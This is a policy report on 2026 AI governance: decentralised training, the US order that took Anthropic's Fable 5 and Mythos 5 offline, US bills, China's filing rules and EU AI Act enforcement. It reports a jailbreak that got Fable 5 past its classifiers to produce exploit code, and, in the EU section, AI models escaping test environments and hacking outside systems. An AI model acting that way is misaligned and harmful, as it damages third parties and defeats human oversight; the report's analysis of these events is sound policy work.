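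Cruz's company, Macrocosmos, tried this in mid-2026 with Orion-100B, using 48 older A100 chips in five American data centres. Compressing the intermediate results 64-fold let it train at about 65% of the speed of chips in one place. Macrocosmos stopped the run after two days because of the cost.

Another company, Pluralis, has also used home computers. It reports that more than 1,700 consumer-grade chips took part in its first public run, which reached about 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP. A run of 10^26 FLOP is about 60,000 times larger. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* lists two later runs, both larger than the first. During the earlier of these, Pluralis-8B, the company's dashboard showed that Pluralis itself was supplying 92% of the computing power.

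| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72.7 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 |
| Pluralis-8B (May 2026) | 8.6 billion | 532 billion | 2.7 × 10^22 |
| Orion-100B (mid-2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10^20 |
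| Pluralis-13B (September 2026) | 13 billion | 62 billion | 5 × 10^21 |

Parameter counts alone are misleading here. Orion-100B is the largest model in the table but had the least training. 0G Labs (2026) claims the record for a 107-billion-parameter model it trained with China Mobile in July 2025, but the announcement doesn't give the number of tokens. Compute can mislead too. Consilience, by the startup Nous Research, scored 24.2% on MMLU, about the same as guessing on four-option questions.

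### How far it could scale

In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest models trained over the internet had used about 1,000 times less compute than Grok 4. But the compute used in these training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold a year for frontier models. If both trends continued, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years.

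Epoch AI concludes that decentralised training runs could keep growing quickly for three to six years but probably won't reach the frontier this decade. It is fairly optimistic about bandwidth, because developers have several ways of reducing traffic that they have not yet combined. Getting enough chips is harder. The world had the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s, many of them idle some of the time, but their owners would need a reason to contribute them. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, is the largest precedent. At its peak, it was fast enough to do about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, although Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) warn in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that AI training is a very different kind of work. Bitcoin miners have spent about $30 billion on equipment, enough to buy a data centre able to do a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

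Epoch AI estimated that Covenant's network ran at 9 × 10^17 FLOP per second, about 300 times slower than the largest data centres. At that speed, the run would have taken six days, but the figures in the Covenant-72B paper imply a speed less than a tenth as high.

None of the later runs in the table came close to Covenant-72B's compute. In April, TAO Daily's *Teutonic is live* quoted Const, a Bittensor developer, promising to train a model with a trillion parameters on the part of the network that Covenant had used. By August, that part of the network had produced a model with 10 billion parameters, according to dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*. If the largest training runs have stayed on trend since Grok 4, the largest at the end of 2026 uses more than 10,000 times as much compute as Covenant-72B did.

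Covenant's method would also need changes to support much larger training runs. At the speed its participants achieved, 10^26 FLOP in 90 days would take about 3,200 participants with 25,000 B200s in total. Each participant would have to download more than 6 terabytes of updates every 20 minutes, and more if the model were larger. Servers could add up the updates first, but then the run would depend on those servers. The run would also need several times as many chips to make up for the loss of quality from having more participants.

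### Which chokepoints are left

*Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) argues that decentralised training could let networks of small actors make capable models without a large cluster. Milton Mueller, a sceptic cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), says that AI compute is just distributed computing, so governing it would require total control of all such computing.

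The participants who trained Covenant-72B used B200s, which US export controls restrict. Spreading the chips across many sites does not reduce the number needed, and probably increases it. For this reason, Kryś and colleagues expect export controls to stay relevant. They also expect large companies to keep their lead, because those companies can use the same methods to link their own data centres. OpenAI and Google have already trained models across several sites.

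Decentralised training makes smuggled chips more useful, because a developer would no longer have to gather small lots from many dealers into one cluster.

This kind of training would weaken controls on buildings and cloud companies more. A participant with eight chips needs only one server, which is too small to be noticed in satellite images or by a power company. Someone could also rent a few servers from each of many cloud companies and stay below every company's reporting threshold, which Kryś and colleagues call "compute structuring". The companies might detect machines that regularly exchange data with one another, but only if they shared their records, and participants who communicate once every 20 or 40 minutes leave little evidence. Covenant's 160 chips together come to about half the limit in the November 2026 rule on renting chips to Chinese companies.

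*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that governments could lose the ability to detect frontier training within a decade if such methods keep scaling. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that training very powerful models on large numbers of home computers will probably never be feasible, so governments can concentrate on data centres. The record so far supports the second view on home computers, but it provides less evidence on whether training could be spread across a few thousand small data centres, which would also be hard to monitor.

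For now, a government could also go after the organisers. Covenant's participants exchanged updates through storage run by one company, Cloudflare, and relied on a validator to choose which updates to use. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Covenant AI left Bittensor in April 2026 and accused its co-founder, Jacob Steeves, of controlling a network that was supposed to have no one in charge. Steeves rejected the allegations, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). Either way, a court could have sent an order to the people and companies involved. Some developers want to remove these central points, and a run without them would be much harder to stop.

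The method may matter sooner for improving existing models. In reinforcement learning, a model practises on problems and learns from its better answers. Generating the answers takes most of the chip time, and separate machines can do it with little communication. Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines in this way for INTELLECT-2. Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* describes a 36-billion-parameter model that the company refined entirely over the internet from an open-weight model. The results are mixed so far. Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, and Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2's successor in a single cluster. Still, a group that downloaded a strong open-weight model could skip the part of training that is hardest to spread out.

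### Signs that the gap is closing

The clearest sign would be a completed run of about 10^25 FLOP. If training compute keeps growing 20-fold a year from Covenant-72B, such a run should appear around March 2027, and one of 10^26 FLOP by the end of that year. If it grows less than fivefold a year, that would mean the gap with the frontier is still widening.

Such a model would also have to score close to recent open-weight models on private tests, since matching one from 2023 is weak evidence of capability near the frontier. The source of the chips would matter too, because a company that provides 92% of them itself could be regulated like any other developer. The most useful result would be a measurement of how much quality a run loses with hundreds or thousands of participants. Covenant never combined the work of more than 20 at a time.

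## The 2026 order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

A model that one American company runs on its own servers is much easier to stop than a training run spread across the internet. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to cut off foreign users of its two newest models. Within hours, Anthropic switched both off for all customers worldwide. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), the government had never before used export controls to take a commercial AI product, rather than hardware, off the market.

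### From a voluntary review to an order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Until then the Trump administration had mostly dismissed worries about AI and national security (Bullock, 2026, *Congress Should Do Something*). After the announcement, some senior officials talked about requiring FDA-style approval before AI models could be released.

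Trump planned to sign an executive order on such models on 21 May but canceled a few hours beforehand. David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, had reportedly raised concerns, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump told reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order*.

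On 2 June he signed a weaker version, Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told several agencies to develop secret tests of models' hacking abilities, and told the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models were strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the government would help choose. The order states that this part does not authorise any mandatory licence for developing or releasing a model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the scheme would have gaps if major developers stayed out or if 30 days was too short to find the risks.

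Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later, on 9 June. They share an underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic made it available only to a small group of partners for defending computer systems. Anyone could use Fable 5, so Anthropic added classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block requests and answers that could help an attacker.

Researchers at Amazon found a way past these safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that their prompts led Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

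The two sides disagree about how serious this was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises both accounts. Sacks said that the technique could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and that the flaws it found were minor and already known.

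The order came in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. It required the company to get a licence to let any foreign national use either model, including its own foreign staff working in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone. Both models were offline by midnight, according to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*. The users who lost access included the UK AI Security Institute, which had been testing the models for dangerous abilities.

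### How the models came back

On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives sent Lutnick a list of questions, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what evidence the department had, whether other models (including open-weight ones) could do the same things, and who would decide when the public got access again.

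Eight days later, Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but only for a list of approved organisations and for Anthropic's foreign staff. He reserved the right to change the list at any time. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Fable 5 stayed restricted. Mythos 5 came back first even though it had fewer safeguards, presumably because the government could choose who used it.

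He withdrew the controls altogether on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic agreed in return to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick said he could bring the restrictions back if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed.

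Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also stops harmless programming requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models, staff to help with the testing, and computing power for government research.

The executive order had described this kind of cooperation as voluntary, but Anthropic agreed to it while the government was keeping Anthropic's best models off the market. OpenAI also cooperated, though it had received no order. At the government's request, it launched GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June to only about 20 approved organisations. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* notes that the list was secret and nobody could apply to join it.

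In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the executive order's process, S&P Global (2026) reported. After that statement, the process is less voluntary in practice than it is in law.

It's hard to tell whether the shutdown made anyone safer. Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and all of them could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. If that is right, attackers lost very little from the shutdown. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and the government may have feared that the same trick would unlock more serious abilities. But Kessler said only that the government had made its own assessment, so almost all the public evidence comes from Anthropic.

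### Does using a model count as an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without a published rule or comment period. The US government used the same kind of letter to stop some of Nvidia's sales in August 2022.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS require a licence for goods that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The order also covered Canadians and Britons, which makes that regulation an odd basis for it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related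 to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the order's breadth unprecedented, although such letters are fairly common in the chip trade.

The department had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. Even the Diffusion Rule would have covered only weights. The law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use another item, and the letter didn't name that item.

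Treating remote use as an export was an even bigger step. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software over a network was not an export, because the foreigners never receive the software. The House voted in January 2026 for a bill on remote access, which also suggests that BIS lacked this power.

Rozenshtein distinguishes between a model's weights, its outputs and access to it. The weights fit export law best, because they are the technology itself. But Fable's users never received them, so a control on weights would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom the company might have needed to repair the safeguards. Some outputs could also count as technology, such as instructions for building a cyberattack tool. That would be a reason to block those answers, but to justify blocking all foreign use, the government would have to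 show that Anthropic's filters couldn't stop them.

The government might have replied that access to a model eventually gives away the technology, because a foreign company can use that access for distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology does not by itself count as a release of it. The rules also let a company give a foreigner in the United States a compiled program, even though a skilled person can sometimes work out the source code from it. Distillation is similarly indirect. The legal case for the order therefore looks weak on remote access, though a court might have deferred more to the government on a question of national security.

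No court ruled on whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers, sued on 23 June because its developers included Canadians working from Canada. It argued that the order went beyond what Congress had authorised, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). Legion dropped the suit once access returned, according to its lawyers in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The government can therefore send another such letter with no ruling against it, and the company that receives it will have to decide whether to shut down before suing.

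### Code, weights and outputs as speech

Even if Congress clearly authorized it, an order of this kind might conflict with the First Amendment. The Bernstein case showed that source code has some protection. The legal memorandum *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* argues that the government could restrict weights more easily than source code, because weights control what a computer does and people can't read them. It is uncertain how far the courts would accept this argument.

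Outputs look more like speech, since most are ordinary sentences that somebody asked to read. An order against working exploit code would restrict fairly little of that speech, while an order against all foreign use also stops a Canadian from asking about medieval history. Legion argued that Fable and its answers were "informational materials", which the International Emergency Economic Powers Act exempts from the President's control. But the letter relied on a different law that has no such exemption, so the argument might not have helped.

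Export rules avoid most of this conflict by excluding published software, meaning software that anyone can get and pass on without restriction. *Harvard Law Review* suggests that Anthropic could have claimed this exception because so many people used Fable. That seems doubtful, because none of them could download it. The exception is very important for open-weight models, because publishing the weights takes them largely outside the rules. Even if a model is not controlled, BIS might still be able to act against someone who gives it to a foreign weapons programme, by treating this as "support" for the programme.

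### Other powers that could reach production

The June order controlled the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic kept the weights, and nothing in the letter stopped it from training its next model. The same memorandum looks for older laws that could apply to training itself. It concludes that these laws can't be combined into a full licensing system, but that several could perform some of its functions.

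The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, comes closest. The Biden administration used it to make developers report on the training and testing of large models. The act also lets the President allocate materials and facilities for national defence, so in theory the President could reserve chips for developers who meet safety conditions, or order other developers to put different work first. No president has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War. The version the memorandum describes ran only until September 2025, so using any of these powers now depends on a later renewal.

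The government could use emergency powers over foreign trade to regulate foreigners who train models on American cloud services. The Biden administration proposed a rule that would have required cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report large training runs. Agencies can also refuse to buy from a company that trains or releases models without a review. This would affect only companies that want government contracts, but a contract could also forbid suppliers from dealing with developers who ignore the conditions.

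The Federal Trade Commission can sue over unfair or deceptive practices. Some of its settlements have required companies to delete models built with illegally collected data, so it can act against finished models case by case.

The strangest candidate is a section of the Communications Act of 1934. In an emergency, it lets the President close any device that emits electromagnetic radiation and could serve as a navigational aid beyond five miles. Someone could argue that this includes data centres that run certain AI systems. No president has used it, and according to the memorandum, one is unlikely to.

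### What the June order could reach

The episode shows that the US government can stop a hosted model from an American company in less than seven hours, without inspectors or a court order. Anthropic thought the decision was wrong but obeyed immediately. The company has offices, staff and customers in the United States, and it controlled the servers.

A government can also control a model through the company that serves it, if the company runs it from its own data centres or through a few cloud providers. In this case that was more convenient than controlling the chip supply, because one letter was enough to take the models offline. R Street argues that export controls work only where there is something physical to track, such as chips with serial numbers, which is mostly true for model files that people have already copied.

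If Anthropic had published Fable's weights on 9 June, the letter would have achieved very little, because people in many countries would have had copies by the evening of 12 June. The exception for published software might also have made the letter unlawful. Lutnick could not have expected a similar letter to make Moonshot switch off Kimi K2.7. He could perhaps have stopped American cloud companies from offering the model, but that would have inconvenienced businesses more than attackers.

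Shutting down a closed model therefore delays access to its abilities until open models have them too. For most abilities, the estimated delay in 2026 is four to ten months. If Anthropic's tests are right, there was no delay for the exploit in Amazon's report.

The power to switch models off also gives foreign customers a reason to avoid American ones. European lawmakers described it as a "kill switch" and said the European Union needed its own AI. A German hospital worried about suddenly losing its supplier could choose an open-weight Chinese model instead. If many customers did the same, the next American order would affect fewer people.

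### Bills, company proposals and the White House Accord

Two days before the letter arrived, Anthropic had asked the government to adopt a similar power. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that developers test their largest models and pay independent evaluators to review the results, and that the government be able to block dangerous releases. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wanted Trump's executive order to go further and make testing mandatory, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In an essay published with the proposal, Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration must certify. OpenAI's own plan, published eight days before Anthropic's, did not let the outside evaluator block a release, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*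 (2026) points out.

In early June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft of a milder measure, the Great American AI Act. It would require frontier developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents, and undergo audits by licensed outside companies. CAISI, the government's testing centre, would get $100 million a year and become something close to a regulator. In exchange, the draft would override state laws on AI development for three years. Bullock calls it the best federal framework so far, but thinks it would do more harm than good as written because it overrides too many state laws.

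On 23 July the two of them introduced the core of the draft as the FRONTIER Act, which narrowed the override so that it covered only state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports. The bill also added a power for the Secretary of Commerce to suspend a model's development, release or use inside the company after finding in writing that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure at least 50 people or do $1 billion of damage. Companies that disobeyed would face fines of up to $10 million a day.

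| | Whom it covers | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 (June) | Developers who volunteer | None |
| Anthropic's framework (June) | Models trained with over 10^25 FLOP, if the company has over $500 million in AI revenue or spends over $1 billion on AI research | The government could block or deter release |
| Great American AI Act (draft, June) | Frontier developers | Unclear, even if an auditor finds a company's precautions inadequate |
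| FRONTIER Act (bill, July) | Anyone who trains a model with over 10^26 operations, with more duties for larger companies | Commerce could suspend training, release or internal use, for 45 days at first and then 90 |
| White House Accord (September) | Companies that sign | None, as the commitments are voluntary |
| Amodei's proposal (November) | Frontier developers | The government could block risky training |

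Amodei's November 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, goes further than Anthropic's June framework. Under its proposal, the government would place evaluators inside the companies and could block training runs that look too risky, which is production control. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

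By December the companies faced deadlines under the White House Accord, the voluntary commitments they had signed with Trump on 29 September. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, about a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

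### Objections to giving the government this power

**Officials could use it arbitrarily.** The June order is good evidence for this worry. In February, the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a risk to its supply chain after the company refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The government reportedly planned no similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, couldn't tell whether the motive was hostility to Anthropic or extreme caution. Kessler confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, hadn't had to approve the letter.

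Defenders of a legal power to block models mostly agree with this criticism and take it as a reason to pass a law. Officials will act in an emergency whether or not Congress has given them a suitable power, and in June they used one written for other purposes. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would get a quick hearing where the government would have to prove its case, and the order would lapse unless the Secretary of Commerce made a fresh finding. No other official, including the President, could restrict a frontier model on grounds of catastrophic risk. These are real limits, but the Secretary would still sign the order, and a company could lose a month of sales before it won.

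**Rules could protect the biggest companies.** Sacks called the November proposal "regulatory capture" when Amodei published it, Axios reported in December. Anthropic would help shape the tests and can afford to pass them. It is already working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a standard for judging jailbreaks.

Supporters reply that the thresholds exempt small developers. Renting the hardware for a 10^25 FLOP training run costs about $16 million, which a start-up could raise, but Anthropic's framework would not cover the start-up until it also had $500 million in revenue or a $1 billion research budget. The FRONTIER Act reserves its heaviest duties for about five companies. These thresholds address the complaint about cost better than the complaint about influence, because those few companies would be the regulator's main source of information.

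Informal control may favour large companies even more than a licence would. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to 20 organisations on a secret list, those customers got a head start that a small firm couldn't apply for. Legion, also a small company, had to sue to find out whether its developers could go back to work.

The government may not know enough. In June it recalled a product that, by Anthropic's count, reached hundreds of millions of people, although neither the government nor the industry had an agreed way to rate the severity of a jailbreak. The Institute for Security and Technology says most of the institutions that OpenAI's plan relies on, including qualified assessors, don't exist yet. The FRONTIER Act would put a new official at the Commerce Department in charge but would give that official no money and no power to demand documents.

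Bullock accepts that the federal government lacks the expertise and argues that this is why Congress should start now. A government needs years to build a competent regulator, and the risks may arrive sooner. State governments are even less equipped. Illinois will require audits of AI companies, but each company will choose and pay its own auditor, so auditors will have a reason to compete by being lenient. A federal agency could license the auditors and set rules on conflicts of interest.

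An agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak is would also help. Anthropic proposes to score each jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score low on added ability and breadth. It might score higher on the other two, since it took little more than asking the model to fix some code. Officials could reasonably disagree about how to weigh those scores, but they would have had to say which ones justified a worldwide shutdown.

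## Rules before and after release in China and the European Union

Lutnick used an export law to stop Fable 5 because the United States had no regular procedure for deciding whether a company could offer an AI model. China and the European Union both have standing rules. In China, a company must clear an official filing process before offering a chatbot to the public. In the EU, a company can release a model without prior approval, but developers of the largest models must assess and reduce the risks, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to investigate and fine them.

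### Who has to file in China

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to anyone who uses AI to generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file the algorithm with the authorities. In practice, officials apply these requirements to nearly all public chatbots and image generators.

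A company's obligations also depend on whose model it uses. Mondaq's *企业AI备案了吗？*, a legal guide from August 2026, explains that an app that only calls an already filed model usually needs just a simpler registration with the local authorities. A company has to file if it runs an unfiled open-source model on its own servers for the public, or if it retrains a filed model so heavily that the result is its own model. Changing a filed model's prompts doesn't trigger this requirement. This partly answers Carpenter's problem of the retrained chemistry assistant, though according to the guide, where the line falls depends on the case and on local officials.

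The Interim Measures exempt companies, universities and other organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the Chinese public. These organisations can train a model of any size without filing it. Nobody needs permission to start training a model, but a company that offers a service to the public must have used lawful training data and must explain its sources to inspectors.

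The Measures don't mention publishing weights. They cover services, so a developer can apparently post a model for download without filing it, and the duty to file falls on whoever then hosts the model for the Chinese public. The export controls China proposed in October 2026 would deal with publication separately.

### What the officials test

China's algorithm registry began in 2022 with software that recommends videos, articles and other content. Companies had ten working days after launch to submit their information. Officials made the process much stricter for generative AI. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by the pseudonymous ChinaTalk contributor Bit Wise, found this through interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024.

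A company now submits its own test results and gives the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) accounts for testing the model before launch. If officials don't like the model's answers, the company adjusts it and the officials test it again. The lawyers disagreed about whether provincial offices test models themselves or only forward the documents to the central CAC.

Experts on Chinese AI policy have disagreed about whether this amounts to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang cited lawyers who said many companies only had to register their assessments. Matt Sheehan thought officials were running a licensing system by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied. Sheehan's description seems closer to what Bit Wise found, since officials could keep a model offline.

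The company's own tests mostly concern what the model says. *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, by Bit Wise, describes a draft standard from May 2024 that lists 31 risks, with the most demanding requirements for political content. The developer must write at least 2,000 test questions and update them monthly. The model must refuse more than 95% of the questions it is supposed to refuse. NetEase, a Chinese technology company that helps others comply, recommends 5,000 to 10,000 questions and a refusal rate of at least 97%, because provincial officials often expect more than the standard requires.

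These tests do not require anyone to try to trick the model. An earlier technical document included an instruction for developers to pay attention to longer-term dangers, such as models that deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but the 2024 draft no longer included it. A successful filing is therefore good evidence that a chatbot avoids forbidden political topics, but weak evidence about whether it could help with a cyberattack.

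### Delay, refusal and enforcement

The number of filings has grown quickly. The figures below come from CAC announcements, as reported in Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*, MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) and ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026).

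| Date | Services filed | Apps and functions registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| End of August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| End of October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The CAC accepted about 50 services a month in the first ten months of 2026, up from 37 a month in 2025. One company can file several services, so the totals do not show how many models or developers China has.

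They also don't show how many companies failed, because the government publishes only successful filings. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company can't really fail, since it can always change the model and try again. A rejection therefore means a delay. In Beijing, the average filing time fell from four months to two after officials began advising companies individually, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). The city was advertising its own service, and the average may leave out companies that are still waiting or have given up.

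Apple waited much longer. It began submitting parts of Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, in early 2025, and the authorities suspended their review that June, according to Sostav's *Apple получила разрешение на запуск Apple Intelligence на iPhone в Китае*. Gurman (2026) reports in *Apple prepares to debut first AI features in China in December* that Apple got preliminary approval in July 2026 and plans to launch in December. It had to accept a filter, developed with Alibaba, that lets the government approve updates to the models. Apple is leaving out its new Siri assistant, which uses Google's Gemini models. Apple is an unusual applicant, but its case shows that the authorities can delay even a very rich company for over a year.

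China seems to enforce its rules actively after launch. In April 2026 the CAC began a campaign against abuses of AI, including failure to file. By early July the authorities had removed more than 14,000 websites, apps and AI agents, according to MLex's *China removes 14,000 illegal AI products in nationwide cleanup* (2026). The campaign covered several kinds of violation, so it isn't clear how many of these products lacked a filing. App stores do some of the checking. Huawei's store now checks for a filing when it reviews AI apps, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】內地整治AI應用亂象行動首階段處置逾1.4萬款違規AI產品*.

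Large companies can expect milder treatment at first. When three ByteDance products failed to label AI-generated content properly, officials summoned the company, warned it and ordered corrections, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】內地網信部門查處多款字節AI產品，涉未落實生成合成內容標識要求* (2026). The authorities can suspend a provider's service if it refuses to make corrections, and can block foreign services that break the rules.

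Chinese police inspections in 2026 found problems that the filing process had missed or that arose later. More than 60% of inspected companies had problems with how they obtained, labelled or used training data, according to Global Times' *Chinese police find AI training data problems at over 60% of firms*. The police also found that most operators had focused their security work on preventing inappropriate answers, which is what the filing tests reward. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国公安部网安局：逾六成受检企业AI训练数据存在合规问题* reports a police warning that a filing is an entry procedure and does not prove that a service is safe.

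### The European Union's duties for large models

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, to have a policy for complying with copyright law and to publish a summary of the training material, according to the Commission's guidelines (reproduced by PPC Land, 2025). The Act adds duties for the most advanced models, which it classifies as having "systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, but the Commission can also designate a model that used less.

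A provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that a model will pass it. Freshfields points out that this can happen before training ends. A 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP at a steady pace passes the 10^25 threshold on the ninth day, and its developer would know this before starting. The Commission may therefore hear about a large run during training, but it has no procedure for refusing one.

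The provider must then assess and reduce the model's systemic risks, document its safety tests, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice describes how to do this. Most of the relevant companies have signed it, according to the European Commission, though Meta declined. The Act does not require an outside evaluator, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes, so the provider can do its own tests.

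Offering a model for download counts as putting it on the EU market, and these duties also apply to open-weight models above the threshold. In this respect, the EU rules are broader than China's filing duty.

### How the Commission has used its powers

The duties began in August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could only hold discussions with providers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, access models to evaluate them, require providers to reduce risks, and impose fines. It can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it may appoint independent experts for its evaluations under an implementing regulation published on EUR-Lex. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

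The first test of these powers concerns unreleased models. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had got out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had broken into three organisations' systems during security tests. A misconfiguration at a testing partner had given Claude real internet access, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*.

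The Commission sent each company two requests for information and received the replies on 24 November. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings in December or January. It had not fined either company or restricted any of their models by early December.

The Act exempts some research and testing before a model goes on the market, which creates a legal difficulty. One Commission official told Punto Informatico (*Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*) that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could also show a failure to assess risks during internal research. That argument would give the Commission more influence over how companies test their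 models, whereas under the official's interpretation it would have to wait until something had gone wrong.

The Commission may also be short of staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

### What a compute threshold does in law

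The EU threshold is a presumption that shifts the burden of proof to the provider. Duties apply automatically once training passes 10^25 FLOP, and a provider who thinks the model is harmless can try to prove it. Without the threshold, the Commission would have to show that a model had dangerous abilities before imposing any duties. Developers also know roughly how much compute a training run will use before it starts, when there is no finished model to test.

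President Biden's 2023 executive order set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP for reporting to the US government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state laws still use the number. California's S.B. 53, for instance, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places extra duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue.

The tenfold difference changes which models are covered. The original GPT-4 and the largest Chinese training runs that Epoch AI had identified by October 2026 each used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so they fall under the EU presumption but below the American thresholds. Grok 4 exceeds both the EU and American thresholds.

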